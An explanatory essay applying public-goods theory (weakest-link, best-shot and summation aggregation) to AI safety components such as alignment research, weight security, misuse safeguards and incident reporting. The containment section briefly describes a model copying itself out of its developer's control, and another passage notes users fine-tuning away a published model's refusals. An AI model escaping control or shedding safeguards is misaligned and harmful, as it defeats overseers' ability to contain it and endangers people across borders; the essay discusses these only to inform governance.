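# Matching international AI institutions to the way each part of AI safety is produced

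## Public goods and the ways national efforts combine

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. Both its benefits and its failures cross borders. A method that kept powerful AI systems under control would protect people in countries that had spent nothing on it, and thieves who copied a dangerous system from one badly guarded company could use it anywhere. Economists call a benefit that spreads this way a public good. They have long studied why governments find such goods hard to supply together, which depends partly on how separate efforts combine. For some goods the weakest effort sets the result, for some the strongest does, and for others only the total counts. Several economists hold that this difference should shape the institution that supplies the good. Efforts combine differently across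 the parts of AI safety, so the argument bears on which international bodies could usefully supply each part.

### Free riding, within states and between them

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can be shut out of it. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, gives a firework display as a local example, since anyone within sight can watch it, and national defence as a country-wide one. A fishery open to all comers is not a public good, because a fish that one crew lands is lost to every other crew, and a government can issue licences and turn unlicensed boats away.

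Together, the two properties invite free riding, which means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A contributor gains little or nothing extra if the good would be provided anyway, and one modest contribution would probably not be enough to provide it otherwise. When enough people reason this way, too little of the good is provided, though all of them would have been better off if everyone had contributed.

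Within a country, the government can make people contribute to public goods, because it can tax them, conscript them and jail those who refuse. The economist Scott Barrett, in the opening chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), regards the state itself as an institution for solving problems of this kind. States have no comparable authority above them. The United Nations (UN) cannot tax; its members owe dues, but membership is voluntary. A state that dislikes a treaty can decline to ratify it. World Health Organization (WHO) health regulations bind members by default, but a member can expressly reject them. Any agreement between states therefore has to enforce itself, which means it must be an equilibrium in which no contributor gains by changing its own choice alone.

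Large numbers make this harder, as Barrett explains using the Great Lakes, which the United States and Canada share. Suppose each country would clean up its pollution only if the other did. If Canada cheats, the United States has every reason to go back to polluting. Canada knows this, so the threat is credible, and carrying it out would hurt Canada. But if well over a hundred countries share the good, cutting back supply to punish one cheat would also harm all the punishers, and the cheat can expect them to carry on as before. Something like this happened when the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases, and other countries went ahead without it.

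### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was simply the sum of what everybody put in. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways that matter in practice. The rule by which separate contributions combine into the total amount of a public good is now known as its aggregation technology. If X stands for the total and x₁, x₂ and so on for the contributions, the three basic rules are:

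- Summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Cuts in greenhouse gases follow the summation rule, because a tonne cut anywhere reduces warming by about the same amount. Hirshleifer illustrates the weakest-link rule with a circular island surrounded by a dike, where each islander maintains one stretch and the sea comes in at the lowest. The best-shot rule applies to discoveries, such as scientific breakthroughs, that benefit everyone once anyone makes them.

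Suppose three states contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, and a donor could give one more unit to either the state that contributes least or the state that contributes most.

| Contributions | Summation | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| 3, 5 and 9 (extra unit to the lowest) | 17 | 3 | 9 |
| 2, 5 and 10 (extra unit to the highest) | 17 | 2 | 10 |

Under summation, a donor need only consider where a unit costs least to produce. Under the weakest-link rule, a unit helps only if it goes to the lowest contributor, and under the best-shot rule, only if it goes to the highest. A state in the middle is therefore a poor choice under either of these two rules.

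In the same example, ten of the sixteen units are wasted under the weakest-link rule, because anything a state contributes above 2 is surplus. Under the best-shot rule, the seven units from the two smaller contributors add nothing. If the states could move their units around without loss, an equal split would raise the weakest-link total from 2 to 5⅓, and concentrating all sixteen in one state would raise the best-shot total from 9 to 16. The total under the summation rule would stay the same however the units were divided. Sandler (2023), in *Global Public Goods*, a presentation to the UN's economic department, reports matching results for national income. He finds that greater equality between countries favours the supply of weakest-link goods, that inequality favours best-shot goods, and that moving income among the contributors to a summation good does not change its supply.

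Raising the weakest-link total also takes more help once the lowest contributor catches up with the next. The first three units given to the state at 2 raise the total by three. After that, two states are at 5, and each further increase of one takes two units. Bringing all three states to 9 would take eleven units altogether.

### Milder forms

Real goods seldom follow the minimum or the maximum strictly. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to his earlier article, gave a formula that covers the ground between the sum and the minimum. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each one a weight:

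X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, this is summation. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights that fall gradually from the lowest contribution to the highest give a weaker-link good, in which the lowest contributions count most but the others still count. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, the total for the three states above is 6.75. The donor's extra unit raises it to 7.75 if it goes to the lowest state and to 7 if it goes to the highest. Reversing the weights gives a better-shot good, in which the highest contributions count most. The total is then 12, and the extra unit adds 1 if it goes to the highest state and ¼ if it goes to the lowest.

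Arce and Sandler (2001) argue in *Transnational public goods* that these milder forms are more common between countries than the strict ones, building on work by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in the 1990s. In their numerical example of a weaker-link good, two units yield a benefit of 4 when two countries give one each and 3 when one country gives both. In their better-shot example, the benefits are 6 and 7 respectively. They class pest control and users' protection of a computer network against viruses as weaker-link, since effort beyond the lowest level still does some good. Vaccine research is one of their better-shot examples. Jonas Salk's killed polio vaccine and Albert Sabin's live one both proved useful, so the second to be developed still added some benefit. Under the milder forms, money that a donor sends to the wrong country loses much of its effect, but not all.

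Economists have since added further rules. Sandler's list includes threshold goods, which yield nothing until combined contributions pass a certain amount. His example is an early-warning system for tsunamis. If the three states needed slightly more than 16 units, the donor's one unit would take them from no benefit to the full benefit, whichever state received it.

### How badly each good runs short

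Hirshleifer distinguished the rules to compare how far voluntary supply falls short under each. He concluded that the shortfall is considerably smaller under the weakest-link rule than under summation, and larger under the best-shot rule.

The weakest-link result holds because no one can free ride on the others. An islander who lets his stretch of the dike sink below his neighbours' floods himself along with them, and one who builds higher than they do gains nothing, so everybody builds to the same height. The good is still somewhat undersupplied, because the least willing contributor sets the common level and has no reason to consider that the others want more. Hirshleifer thought the weakest-link rule explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing his duty, which is close to what the rule describes. Under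 the best-shot rule, one contributor supplies the good, considering only his own benefit, and the others stop contributing.

Barrett seems to reach the opposite conclusion about best-shot goods. He expects a single country to supply one unprompted if the good is worth more to that country than its whole cost. Polio vaccine met this condition in the United States, where a private charity, the March of Dimes, paid for the research behind both vaccines. The two economists are mostly discussing different cases. A vaccine is all or nothing, so a country that values it enough pays for all of it, and the rest of the world gets the same vaccine. When the amount can vary, the leading country stops at the level that suits itself. When no single country values even an all-or-nothing good enough to cover its cost, as with vaccines against diseases that spare rich countries, someone has to organise a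 joint purchase. The prospects of a good therefore depend on the costs and benefits to each country as well as on the aggregation technology.

### Barrett's five types

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) sorts global public goods into five types. Three of them are the rules above, though he calls best-shot goods "single best efforts" and summation goods "aggregate efforts". He adds mutual restraint, which states supply by not doing something, and coordination, which they supply by doing the same thing. AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI, reproduced his table comparing the types and then applied them to AI. His comparison follows, with one of his examples for each type.

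| Type | Example | Is cooperation needed? | Is shared finance needed? | Is enforcement hard? | Usual institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort (best-shot) | Defence against asteroids | Often, to settle what to do and who pays | When several states provide the good together | Not normally | Treaties, or bodies such as the UN |
| Weakest-link | Eradicating a disease | Yes, to set minimum standards for all | In some cases | Yes, unless coordination is enough | World Health Assembly or Security Council resolutions, customary law |
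| Aggregate effort (summation) | Slowing climate change | Yes, to fix each state's share of the action | Yes, with rich countries helping poorer ones | Yes | Treaties |
| Mutual restraint | A ban on nuclear tests | Yes, to agree what not to do | No | Yes | Treaties, norms, customary law |
| Coordination | Standards for measuring time | Yes, to choose the standard | No | No, once enough states take part | Non-binding resolutions, sometimes treaties |

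The five types differ more in whether they need financing and enforcement than in whether they need cooperation, which all five need at least some of the time. Slowing climate change requires both financing and enforcement. A test ban needs no financing, but each party has to trust or verify the others. A common standard needs neither, because a country that departs from it mainly hurts itself. For example, Gibraltar, which borders Spain, switched to driving on the right in 1929 to reduce accidents in the traffic between them.

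Smallpox illustrates the exception in the entry for weakest-link goods. Once every other country has eliminated a disease, the last one can end it everywhere and stop vaccinating. If stopping vaccination saves that country more than the final push costs, coordination is enough, perhaps with money for countries too poor to act. Otherwise, the last country has to be paid or pressured to act.

Specialists sometimes classify the same good differently. Barrett's table lists peacekeeping as a single best effort, whereas Sandler lists the deployment of peacekeepers under summation. Barrett treats nuclear non-proliferation as mutual restraint, while Arce and Sandler treat its promotion as better-shot. Barrett's table lists the ozone layer as an aggregate effort, and his paper from the previous year also treats it as an instance of mutual restraint. These differences need not be mistakes, but a classification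 means little unless it names the contributors and what they contribute. Non-proliferation is mutual restraint if the contribution is a decision not to build a bomb, made by every state that might build one. It is better-shot if the contribution is pressure on those states from the few powers that can exert it, because the largest effort then counts most.

Anomaly (2009) makes a different complaint in a review of the book: Barrett stretches the idea of a public good too far when he applies it to human rights and to bans on cloning. Anomaly thinks the framework is attractive because it deals with outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial whatever their moral commitments, and that it loses this advantage when an analyst counts as a public good something he merely thinks people ought to want.

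### The case for tailoring institutions

In his paper for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett concludes that different goods need different kinds of remedy. He recommends first assessing the good, the countries concerned and the incentives that lead them to undersupply it, then devising a strategy to change those incentives, and only then building or reforming an institution to carry out the strategy. A treaty, for example, can help with a summation good, because most of the benefit survives if a few small countries stay out. It may be the wrong instrument for a weakest-link good, which needs every country to take part, because states are free not to sign.

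Barrett uses the example of oil pollution at sea, where negotiators tried two designs on the same problem. Tankers used to fill their empty oil tanks with ballast water and flush the mixture into the ocean. From the 1920s governments tried to limit how much oil ships could release in particular zones, but nobody could monitor or enforce the limits. In the 1970s they switched to a common equipment standard that required separate tanks for ballast. Inspectors could see whether a ship had these tanks, and ports could turn away ships that didn't. Each port that enforced the rule gave shipowners a stronger reason to comply, so the standard was largely self-enforcing. By November 2003 the agreement had 127 parties with almost 97 per cent of the world's tonnage, and Barrett describes compliance as perfect.

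Buchholz and Sandler's (2021) survey of the field, *Global Public Goods*, broadly supports the idea but gives the aggregation technology a smaller role. It lists the technology as one of four properties that influence how well a good will be supplied and what form of intervention it needs, along with non-rivalry, non-excludability and the range over which benefits spread.

Cost may matter more than any of these. Barrett credits much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, to its design, especially its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Anomaly replies that chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals it restricted, had cheap and effective substitutes while clean energy did not, and that this helps explain why the Montreal and Kyoto treaties looked so different in the first place. Barrett cites a US Environmental Protection Agency estimate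 that supports this reply, according to which the United States would have gained 65 times its costs by making the Montreal cuts alone. A treaty has an easier task when its leading member would have acted anyway, and Barrett counts ozone and smallpox among the relatively easy cases.

The argument for tailoring is that a mismatched institution will waste effort or fail even where countries are willing to cooperate, as the early limits on oil discharges did. A well-matched institution may still fail to deliver the good. In AI safety, an agency built to pool research money would do little for a part of the problem in which the least careful country sets the level of safety, and an inspectorate built to raise that country's standards would do little for a part that needs one very good laboratory.

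## Sorting the components of AI safety by type

AI safety has no single aggregation technology, so anyone matching institutions to it has to break it into components and sort those first.

### Five questions

Five questions will place most components:

1. What exactly is the component?
2. Who are the contributors, and what does each of them contribute?
3. Whose extra unit of effort would make everyone safer?
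4. Does a contributor help by making an effort, by abstaining from something, or by doing the same as the others?
5. Are the answers likely to change?

A component needs a narrow name because a broad one usually mixes types. Computer security, for instance, includes both inventing better defenses and installing them on every server. One good inventor can supply the whole world with a defense, but attackers will look for a server that lacks it. A name is narrow enough when it is clear what counts as one contribution, such as a new method, a secured server or a filed report.

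The contributors may be states, companies or research groups, and some of these sit inside others. If a country has three AI companies, it guards AI systems against theft only as well as the worst guarded of the three does. The rule can also differ between levels. Research money from several agencies adds up within a country, while between countries the strongest programme may be all that matters. Publications on AI often consider different contributors. AI Impacts considered a future in which governments lead AI development, while *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) is about private companies competing with one another.

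A component's type depends on whose extra effort makes everyone safer. One can test this by comparing the effect of the same amount of extra effort from the most careful contributor and from the least careful one, with everyone else's effort unchanged. If only the most careful contributor's extra effort helps, the component is best-shot. If only the least careful contributor's helps, it is weakest-link. If both help equally, it is summation. Often both help but one helps much more, which suggests a better-shot component if the most careful contributor's effort helps more and a weaker-link component if the least careful contributor's does.

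Most contributions are efforts, but some components depend on contributors abstaining (mutual restraint) or matching one another (coordination). These two types differ in what a lone contributor would gain by departing from the common practice. A state that keeps building when others have stopped gains a lead over them, whereas a laboratory that reports test results on a different scale from everyone else mostly inconveniences itself. Restraint resembles the weakest-link rule, since the least restrained state sets the level for all. It is a separate category because holding back takes little money or skill. A state that fails to do it is usually unwilling rather than unable, so a donor cannot solve the problem with equipment or training.

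A component's type changes when technology spreads, secrets leak, or researchers finish a discovery and the remaining work is to get people to use it. Each classification should therefore include the conditions that would change it.

### Classifications in the literature

AI Impacts applied Barrett's five types to "friendly AI", by which it meant a safe superintelligence that benefits all of humanity. It classed the technical problems, such as giving the system the right values and keeping it under control, as a single best effort. One country might find them worth solving alone, as it might with defence against asteroids. It classed restraint in seizing the benefits as mutual restraint, because a government that controlled a superintelligence might give it values that favoured its own country or political allies, and the rest of humanity would be safe from this only if governments chose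 not to do it.

AI Impacts said that technical safety is a single best effort only "in isolation". Countries that feared a rival's lead would race to build the system first, and might skimp on safety work they would otherwise have thought worth paying for. A component that looks easy to supply can therefore run short because another component has failed. Analysts who sort components by type will miss this unless they also ask how the components affect one another.

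*Collective action on artificial intelligence* (de Neufville and Baum, 2021) uses a coarser division. It defines collective action as the actions of two or more agents that combine to achieve a result. According to de Neufville's summary, the paper separates problems that depend mainly on a single actor from problems that require many actors to contribute. Best-shot components belong to the first group, and weakest-link and summation components both belong to the second, although a donor would send money to different places for each of those two.

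They also ask whether individual and group interests converge, as when developers settle on a common platform, or diverge, as they can in a race. This is close to the difference between coordination and mutual restraint. They do not treat every race as harmful, since some might bring useful AI sooner. They also distinguish goods by whether anyone can be excluded from them. A safety method that its discoverer keeps secret is not yet a public good, however much it would help others.

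Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, offer examples of all three main types:

- Best-shot: advances in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and in robustness, which means keeping a system reliable in difficult conditions.
- Weakest-link: basic safety capabilities and monitoring in every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI. They compare this to disease surveillance, which has to cover every country because an outbreak can start in any of them.
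- Summation: the joint development of standards for assessing safety. They compare this to controls on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which needed the countries that made them and the countries that used them.

They agree with AI Impacts on technical research but disagree with Barrett on standards, since he lists standards for measuring time and for oil tankers under coordination. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "standard", which can refer to three different things. Writing a standard takes expert work, and contributions to it may well add up. Using a common format, such as a shared way of reporting test results, is coordination, because each user gains from matching the others. Obeying a demanding rule costs money, which a company can save by going elsewhere. Blomquist and colleagues warn of this "regulatory flight", in which developers move to places with lighter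 rules. Their warning suggests that the strictness of safety rules is a weakest-link component, which fits poorly with their comparison to the ozone layer. Eliminating a tonne of chemicals in one country is a benefit even if another country does nothing, but a strict safety rule in one country may protect nobody if the dangerous work moves.

Blomquist and colleagues also do not include restraint among their types, although they describe the problem. They write that states may neglect safety for fear that competitors will spend the same money on offensive capabilities or economic advantage.

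In a more recent paper from international relations, *Global, selective, or both?*, von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge (2026) examine whether each of seven goals that states might pursue together needs global cooperation or can succeed in a smaller group. They expect a smaller group to be of no use in preventing the spread of harmful AI. They think sharing knowledge and best practice works best globally but still has some benefit in a smaller group. These conclusions fit the aggregation rules fairly well, because leaving out one major power can ruin a weakest-link effort but only shrinks a pool of shared knowledge.

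### Eight components

The table applies the five questions to eight components. Evaluation science and incident reporting have two entries each because each still contains more than one kind of work.

| Component | Contributors | Whose extra effort makes everyone safer | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment methods | Research groups and their funders | The strongest group, then others trying different approaches | Better-shot |
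| Evaluation science | AI safety institutes, companies, universities | The strongest group for new methods, anyone for testing more systems | Better-shot for methods, summation for coverage |
| Security of model weights | Holders of dangerous models | Mainly the least careful holder | Weaker-link |
| Safeguards against misuse | Providers of capable models | The provider with the poorest safeguards | Weakest-link |
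| Containment during testing | Everyone who tests capable systems | The least careful tester | Weakest-link |
| Incident reporting | Companies, users, governments | Anyone for lessons, the likeliest to stay silent for alarms | Summation for lessons, weakest-link for alarms |
| Restraint in development | States and companies able to build the most advanced systems | Whoever is least willing to hold back | Mutual restraint |
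| Common standards | Everyone who would use the standard | Nobody alone, until enough others adopt it | Coordination |

Alignment methods are techniques for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend. They resemble a best-shot component because once someone has published a good method, a weaker one from another group adds little. The milder form fits better, though, because nobody knows in advance which approach will work, and a second method that fails in different circumstances from the first would still be useful, as a second polio vaccine was. The AI Safety Project proposed in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) rests on the same reasoning. It would bring together the world's leading experts and give them a large supply of computing power and access to companies' models. Such a project is justified only if a concentrated effort achieves more than the same people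 would achieve separately.

Alignment methods may not be fully public, however. Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can improve oversight but also help people build riskier applications. They count alignment research among the work most closely tied to capability, and they expect the major AI powers to resist sharing advances that confer a strategic advantage. They also point out that AI researchers have usually published openly, so knowledge has spread despite attempts to restrict it. If researchers stopped publishing openly, the strongest effort would set the level of safety only for those who made it and their allies.

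Evaluation science is the study of how to measure what an AI system can do and how it behaves. Devising tests resembles alignment research, because everyone can use the best test. Running tests is mostly summation, because companies, universities and AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced AI systems and study their risks) can each cover a different model, language or kind of danger. But their contributions add up only if they divide the work. If ten institutes run the same test on the same model, nine of them are only checking the first one's result. Testing protocols are also easier to share than alignment methods because, according to Blomquist and colleagues, most of them do not advance capabilities. The exception they give is evaluation that itself requires sophisticated AI reasoning.

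Model weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Thieves need only one copy of a dangerous model, so they will prefer the holder who guards it worst. Suppose five companies hold equally dangerous models. Four of them each face a 1 per cent risk of theft in a year, and the fifth faces a 20 per cent risk. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is about 23 per cent. If the fifth company halves its risk, the chance drops to about 14 per cent. If the other four all halve theirs instead, it drops only to about 22 per cent. Because their extra effort still does some good, protecting weights is a weaker-link component rather than one that depends strictly on the minimum. A company that guards a feeble model badly endangers nobody else and should not count as a contributor.

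Safeguards against misuse keep users from getting harmful help, for example by training a model to refuse certain requests or closing abusers' accounts. A user whom one provider turns away can try another, or reach a foreign service through a virtual private network, which hides the user's location. This makes the component weakest-link among providers whose models are good enough to cause the harm in question. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge are less worried because they think governments can in principle regulate the use of large general-purpose models within their own borders, and that differences between countries in how people use these models matter less than differences in how companies build them. Their example is domestic surveillance, which mainly harms people in the country that practises it. Their argument does not extend to someone who gets help with a weapon in one country and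 uses the weapon in another, so "misuse" is too broad a category unless one specifies whether the harm crosses borders.

Containment during testing means keeping a system from reaching outside computers while people test what it can do. One escape might be enough to cause harm in many countries, so everyone's protection depends on the least careful tester of a capable system. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is. Mengesha finds that companies' current safety policies have no explicit triggers or response plans for such a case. Testers have some selfish reason to be careful, since an escaped system may damage their own computers first, but most of the possible harm would fall on others.

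Incident reporting involves at least three kinds of work. Lessons follow the summation rule, because each report of a failure or near miss adds to what everyone can learn. An alarm has to come from the place where the trouble began, and prompt reporting elsewhere cannot replace it. International health rules reflect this by obliging states to report signs of an outbreak within a fixed time. Reporters also need a shared vocabulary, which is a coordination good. The International Atomic Energy Agency supplies one for nuclear incidents, so governments do not have to argue over terms during a crisis. Mengesha, who draws both comparisons, thinks a vocabulary will be harder to agree on for AI, where one failure can spread from computer networks to the safety systems of a biological laboratory.

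Companies have reasons to withhold every kind of report they owe. Mengesha argues that the benefits of preparing for failures are widely shared, while the burden falls on those who have to slow their work, narrow a product's release or pay for standby capacity. Companies also gain bargaining power over regulators and competitors by keeping their intentions vague. If the companies with the most to hide sent the fewest reports, a count of reports would therefore overstate how well the system is working.

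Restraint in development means not building or releasing a system above some level of capability until there is good evidence that it is safe. Askell and colleagues explain why this is hard for companies. Testing a system, delaying its release or abandoning it costs money and may lose a company its lead over competitors, so each company may take more risk than it would like. They acknowledge that the problem depends on how much a company gains by being first. In some markets late entrants do better than pioneers, and a company that is far ahead in a continuing race has less reason to trade safety for speed. Where being first is worth little, companies lose little by holding back, and restraint becomes more like a coordination problem.

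This restraint differs from the one that concerned AI Impacts, which was about who would benefit from a finished system. A state could comply with one while breaking the other. The literature review *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reports that papers on the subject largely agree that competition undermines safety precautions, and disagree mainly about whether developers and states can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

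Uncertainty makes restraint harder still. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they do not know the threshold for catastrophe, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. AI developers similarly do not know what level of capability would make a system catastrophic.

Common standards are a coordination good only when they are shared formats, units or definitions. Nobody gains much by being the first to adopt one, but once enough others have adopted it, few want to be left out. The strictness of safety rules belongs under the component the rules protect. For example, the strictness of a rule about guarding model weights is part of weight security.

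### Discovery and adoption

Alignment methods and containment techniques both start as discoveries, but a discovery protects only the places where people use it. A simple formula shows how the two stages combine:

safety = quality of the best method × lowest adoption rate

Quality is the share of possible harm that the method prevents where developers use it, and the adoption rate is the share of a country's advanced systems on which they use it. The formula takes the highest quality and the lowest adoption rate, so quality is a best-shot component and adoption is a weakest-link one.

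| Quality of the best method | Lowest adoption rate | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

If a method prevents 90 per cent of harm but the country that uses it least applies it to only a fifth of its systems, the safety level is 0.18. Research that perfected the method would raise the level to 0.20, the maximum at that adoption rate. Doubling the lowest adoption rate without improving the method would raise it to 0.36.

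When the method is poor, improving it matters more than spreading it. With a quality of 0.1 and the same lowest adoption rate of 0.2, safety is 0.02. Doubling adoption would raise it to 0.04, while research that raised the quality to 0.9 would raise it to 0.18. The component therefore changes type as the research succeeds, and money should go first to the laboratories and later to the laggards.

The two parts can also affect each other. Suppose researchers could offer a cheaper method with a quality of only 0.7, and developers in the most reluctant country would apply it to half of their systems. Safety would be 0.35, almost double what the better method achieves. This supports research into safety methods that cost little to use or that make a product better. Blomquist and colleagues list reliability improvements that enhance performance among the work that is hard to separate from capabilities.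 Because such methods also improve capabilities, governments are more reluctant to share them, but developers are more willing to adopt them.

The calculated safety level can change greatly depending on whether it uses the lowest adoption rate or the average. Suppose a method has a quality of 0.9, and three countries apply it to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9 of their systems. The safety level is 0.18 using the lowest rate and 0.54 using the average rate of 0.6. The average is the right measure for ordinary accidents that harm a system's own users, since each additional safe system prevents some of them. The lowest rate is the better measure when a single unprotected system could cause a worldwide disaster. People who disagree about whether to fund research or adoption may do so because they have different dangers in mind.

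### Weakest links among a few states

A careless state endangers others only if someone there has a dangerous system. Take the three states that contribute 2, 5 and 9 units, and suppose that the state contributing 2 has no company able to build a dangerous model. The level of safety is then 5. A donor who helps the lowest state reach 3 does not raise that level, while giving the same unit to the state at 5 would raise it to 6.

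Researchers disagree about how many states belong in the calculation. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge observe that the most advanced AI comes from a few places. They call an arrangement global if it includes all the major AI powers, so a fairly short list of members could meet their requirement for preventing the spread of harmful AI. Blomquist and colleagues include every jurisdiction where people develop or deploy AI, which is almost all of them. The right list depends on the component. The security of weights depends on the few places where companies keep advanced models, while monitoring for misuse has to cover everywhere people run those models.

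The list can also grow, because training a model of a given ability may become cheaper and companies can move. Barrett's examples of weakest-link problems include the reflagging of ships, in which owners register their vessels wherever the rules suit them. An AI company could similarly move its work to escape regulation, and a state with no AI industry today could become the weakest link by inviting it in. A sensible list would therefore include states that could plausibly host such a company.

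A threat to stop cooperating is more credible among a few states than among a hundred, which favors a short list. But the states on this list are competitors. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that an advanced country outside these rivalries could lead on safety, though they note that the states with the most advanced AI are currently in strategic competition with one another.

### When model weights become public

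Some developers publish the weights of their models, so that anyone can download and run them. This changes several components of AI safety, including the security of the weights, which is a weaker-link component among those who hold them until publication. After that, guarding the weights of that model makes no difference, because nobody can recall the copies.

Safeguards also change when a model is published. Von Ingersleben-Seip and Mügge explain that anyone with a trained model, a dataset and some technical knowledge can fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behaviour. They see this as an opportunity for governments to bring models into line with local values, but malicious users can also remove the refusals that the developer put in. Before publication, the contributors are the model's providers, whom a regulator can find, but afterwards everyone with a copy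 is a potential contributor and the level of protection depends on the least scrupulous of them.

Keeping models of a given ability private requires restraint from every company that has one. If ten companies have models of similar ability and nine keep theirs private, the tenth decides whether the public has such a model. Publishing can also help other components of AI safety, because independent researchers can study a public model directly, which lets more people contribute to alignment and evaluation.

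Once a model's weights are published, protection against its misuse depends largely on the people it might harm and on those who respond when something goes wrong. Software owners can fix weaknesses before attackers find them, and each fix helps whether or not others do the same. Mengesha's case for preparing a response is strongest for these models. Even prevention that works 99 per cent of the time is unlikely to contain every failure in a complex system, and companies' safety policies concentrate almost entirely on prevention. Mengesha still considers prevention the better use of resources against risks to human survival, and it can work for a model whose weights remain private.

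## Designing for weakest-link components: capacity, monitoring and enforcement

The security of model weights, safeguards against misuse and containment during testing all depend mainly on the least careful contributor. An institution for these components has to raise the lowest contribution, which requires knowing why it is low.

### Matching, and paying the shortfall

Suppose two states contribute to a weakest-link component. Each unit of the minimum is worth 2 to each state, and each unit that a state contributes costs it 1. If x is a state's own contribution and y is the other's, then

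gain = 2 × min(x, y) − x

If the other state contributes 4 units, matching it gives 8 − 4 = 4. Contributing 3 gives 6 − 3 = 3, and contributing 5 gives 8 − 5 = 3. Matching is also the best reply to any other number, so every common level is an equilibrium, including zero. Both states prefer a high common level, since each gains 1 from every matched unit, but neither can reach one by raising its own contribution alone.

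Now suppose a unit costs one of the states 2.5, perhaps because it has few security engineers. It would lose 0.5 on every matched unit, so it contributes nothing. The richer state, whose cost is still 1, then contributes nothing either, because its units would be wasted. If the richer state pays 0.5 towards each of the poorer state's units, the poorer state breaks even and the richer one gains 2 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 per unit. The richer state still gains if it pays anything less than 1 per unit, so the two states can bargain over any payment between 0.5 and 1.

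The richer state gains only because the poorer one still bears most of its own cost. Paying the whole 2.5 would bring the richer state's spending to 3.5 per unit, for a benefit of 2. The payment also has to depend on the contribution. A poorer state that received the money without conditions would still lose 0.5 on each unit it contributed, so it would do better to keep the money and contribute nothing.

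Caparrós and Finus (2016), in *Public good agreements under the weakest-link technology*, studied agreements among any number of states, using examples such as money laundering and migration policy. They found that identical states need no agreement, while states that differ need one but cannot sustain it without transfers of money. With transfers, differences between states can help, and an agreement that includes every state can be stable. The most favourable case is when most states would provide little on their own and a few would provide much more. Weight security may roughly fit this case if a few holders of advanced models already spend heavily on it and the rest do not.

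### Three reasons for falling short

A low contribution can have three causes, and an outside observer may not be able to tell them apart. The table describes each cause using the example.

| Why the state falls short | Value of a unit of the minimum | Cost of a unit | Gain from contributing a unit | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It lacks the means | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 | Capacity-building |
| It doubts the others | 2 | 1 | 1 if they match it, −1 if they do not | Monitoring |
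| It gains by falling short | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | Enforcement |

Capacity-building lowers the cost of contributing a unit. For the state that lacks the means, cutting that cost from 2.5 to below 2 is enough to make contributing worthwhile. A state that values the minimum at only 0.5 would need its cost cut by more than half, and it has little reason to make good use of training. A penalty above 0.5 for each missing unit would change its choice. The same penalty would also give the poor state a reason to contribute, but would leave it worse off and might drive it out of the agreement. Monitoring helps neither state, because neither would contribute more even if it knew that everyone else had.

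States also have reasons to hide whether they lack the means or the will to do their part. Arce and Sandler warn that when states differ, each may misstate its preferences to get better terms. A state that does not want to pay can claim it is too poor and ask for money. Offering equipment and engineers partly tests this claim, since a state that lacks only the means will usually accept them and use them.

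### Doubt in the laboratory

Experiments suggest that the state that doubts the others is not the easiest to deal with, even though it has the means and the motive to contribute. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, divided 107 students into seven groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, every student picked a whole number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest number, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own number. The ratio of benefit to cost was therefore 2 to 1, as in the example above.

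Each student earned $1.30 in a round if everyone picked 7 and 70 cents if everyone picked 1. In the large groups, about a third of the students started at 7, but by the fourth round the lowest number in every group was 1, and it stayed there. Most of the pairs who played together throughout a session settled on 7. When the experimenters removed the cost of picking a high number, nearly all the students in the large groups picked 7, but their choices fell again once the cost returned. A temporary subsidy may therefore raise contributions without building lasting trust.

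The larger the group, the more confident a state must be in each of the others before it contributes. Suppose a state considers contributing ten units and expects each of the others to contribute either ten or nothing. It gains 10 if they all contribute and loses 10 if any of them doesn't, so it should contribute only if it thinks the chance that they all will is better than a half. It needs to be 50 per cent sure of one other state, 84 per cent sure of each of four, or 95 per cent sure of each of fourteen. A state in a large group can therefore decline to contribute without being selfish or mistaken.

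*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (Gudmundsson and Hougaard, 2026) reports that later experiments have found the same failure, with rare exceptions. This limits how useful Caparrós and Finus's result about identical states is to a designer. Identical states need no agreement if they all pick the best equilibrium, but the students faced identical payoffs and still picked the worst.

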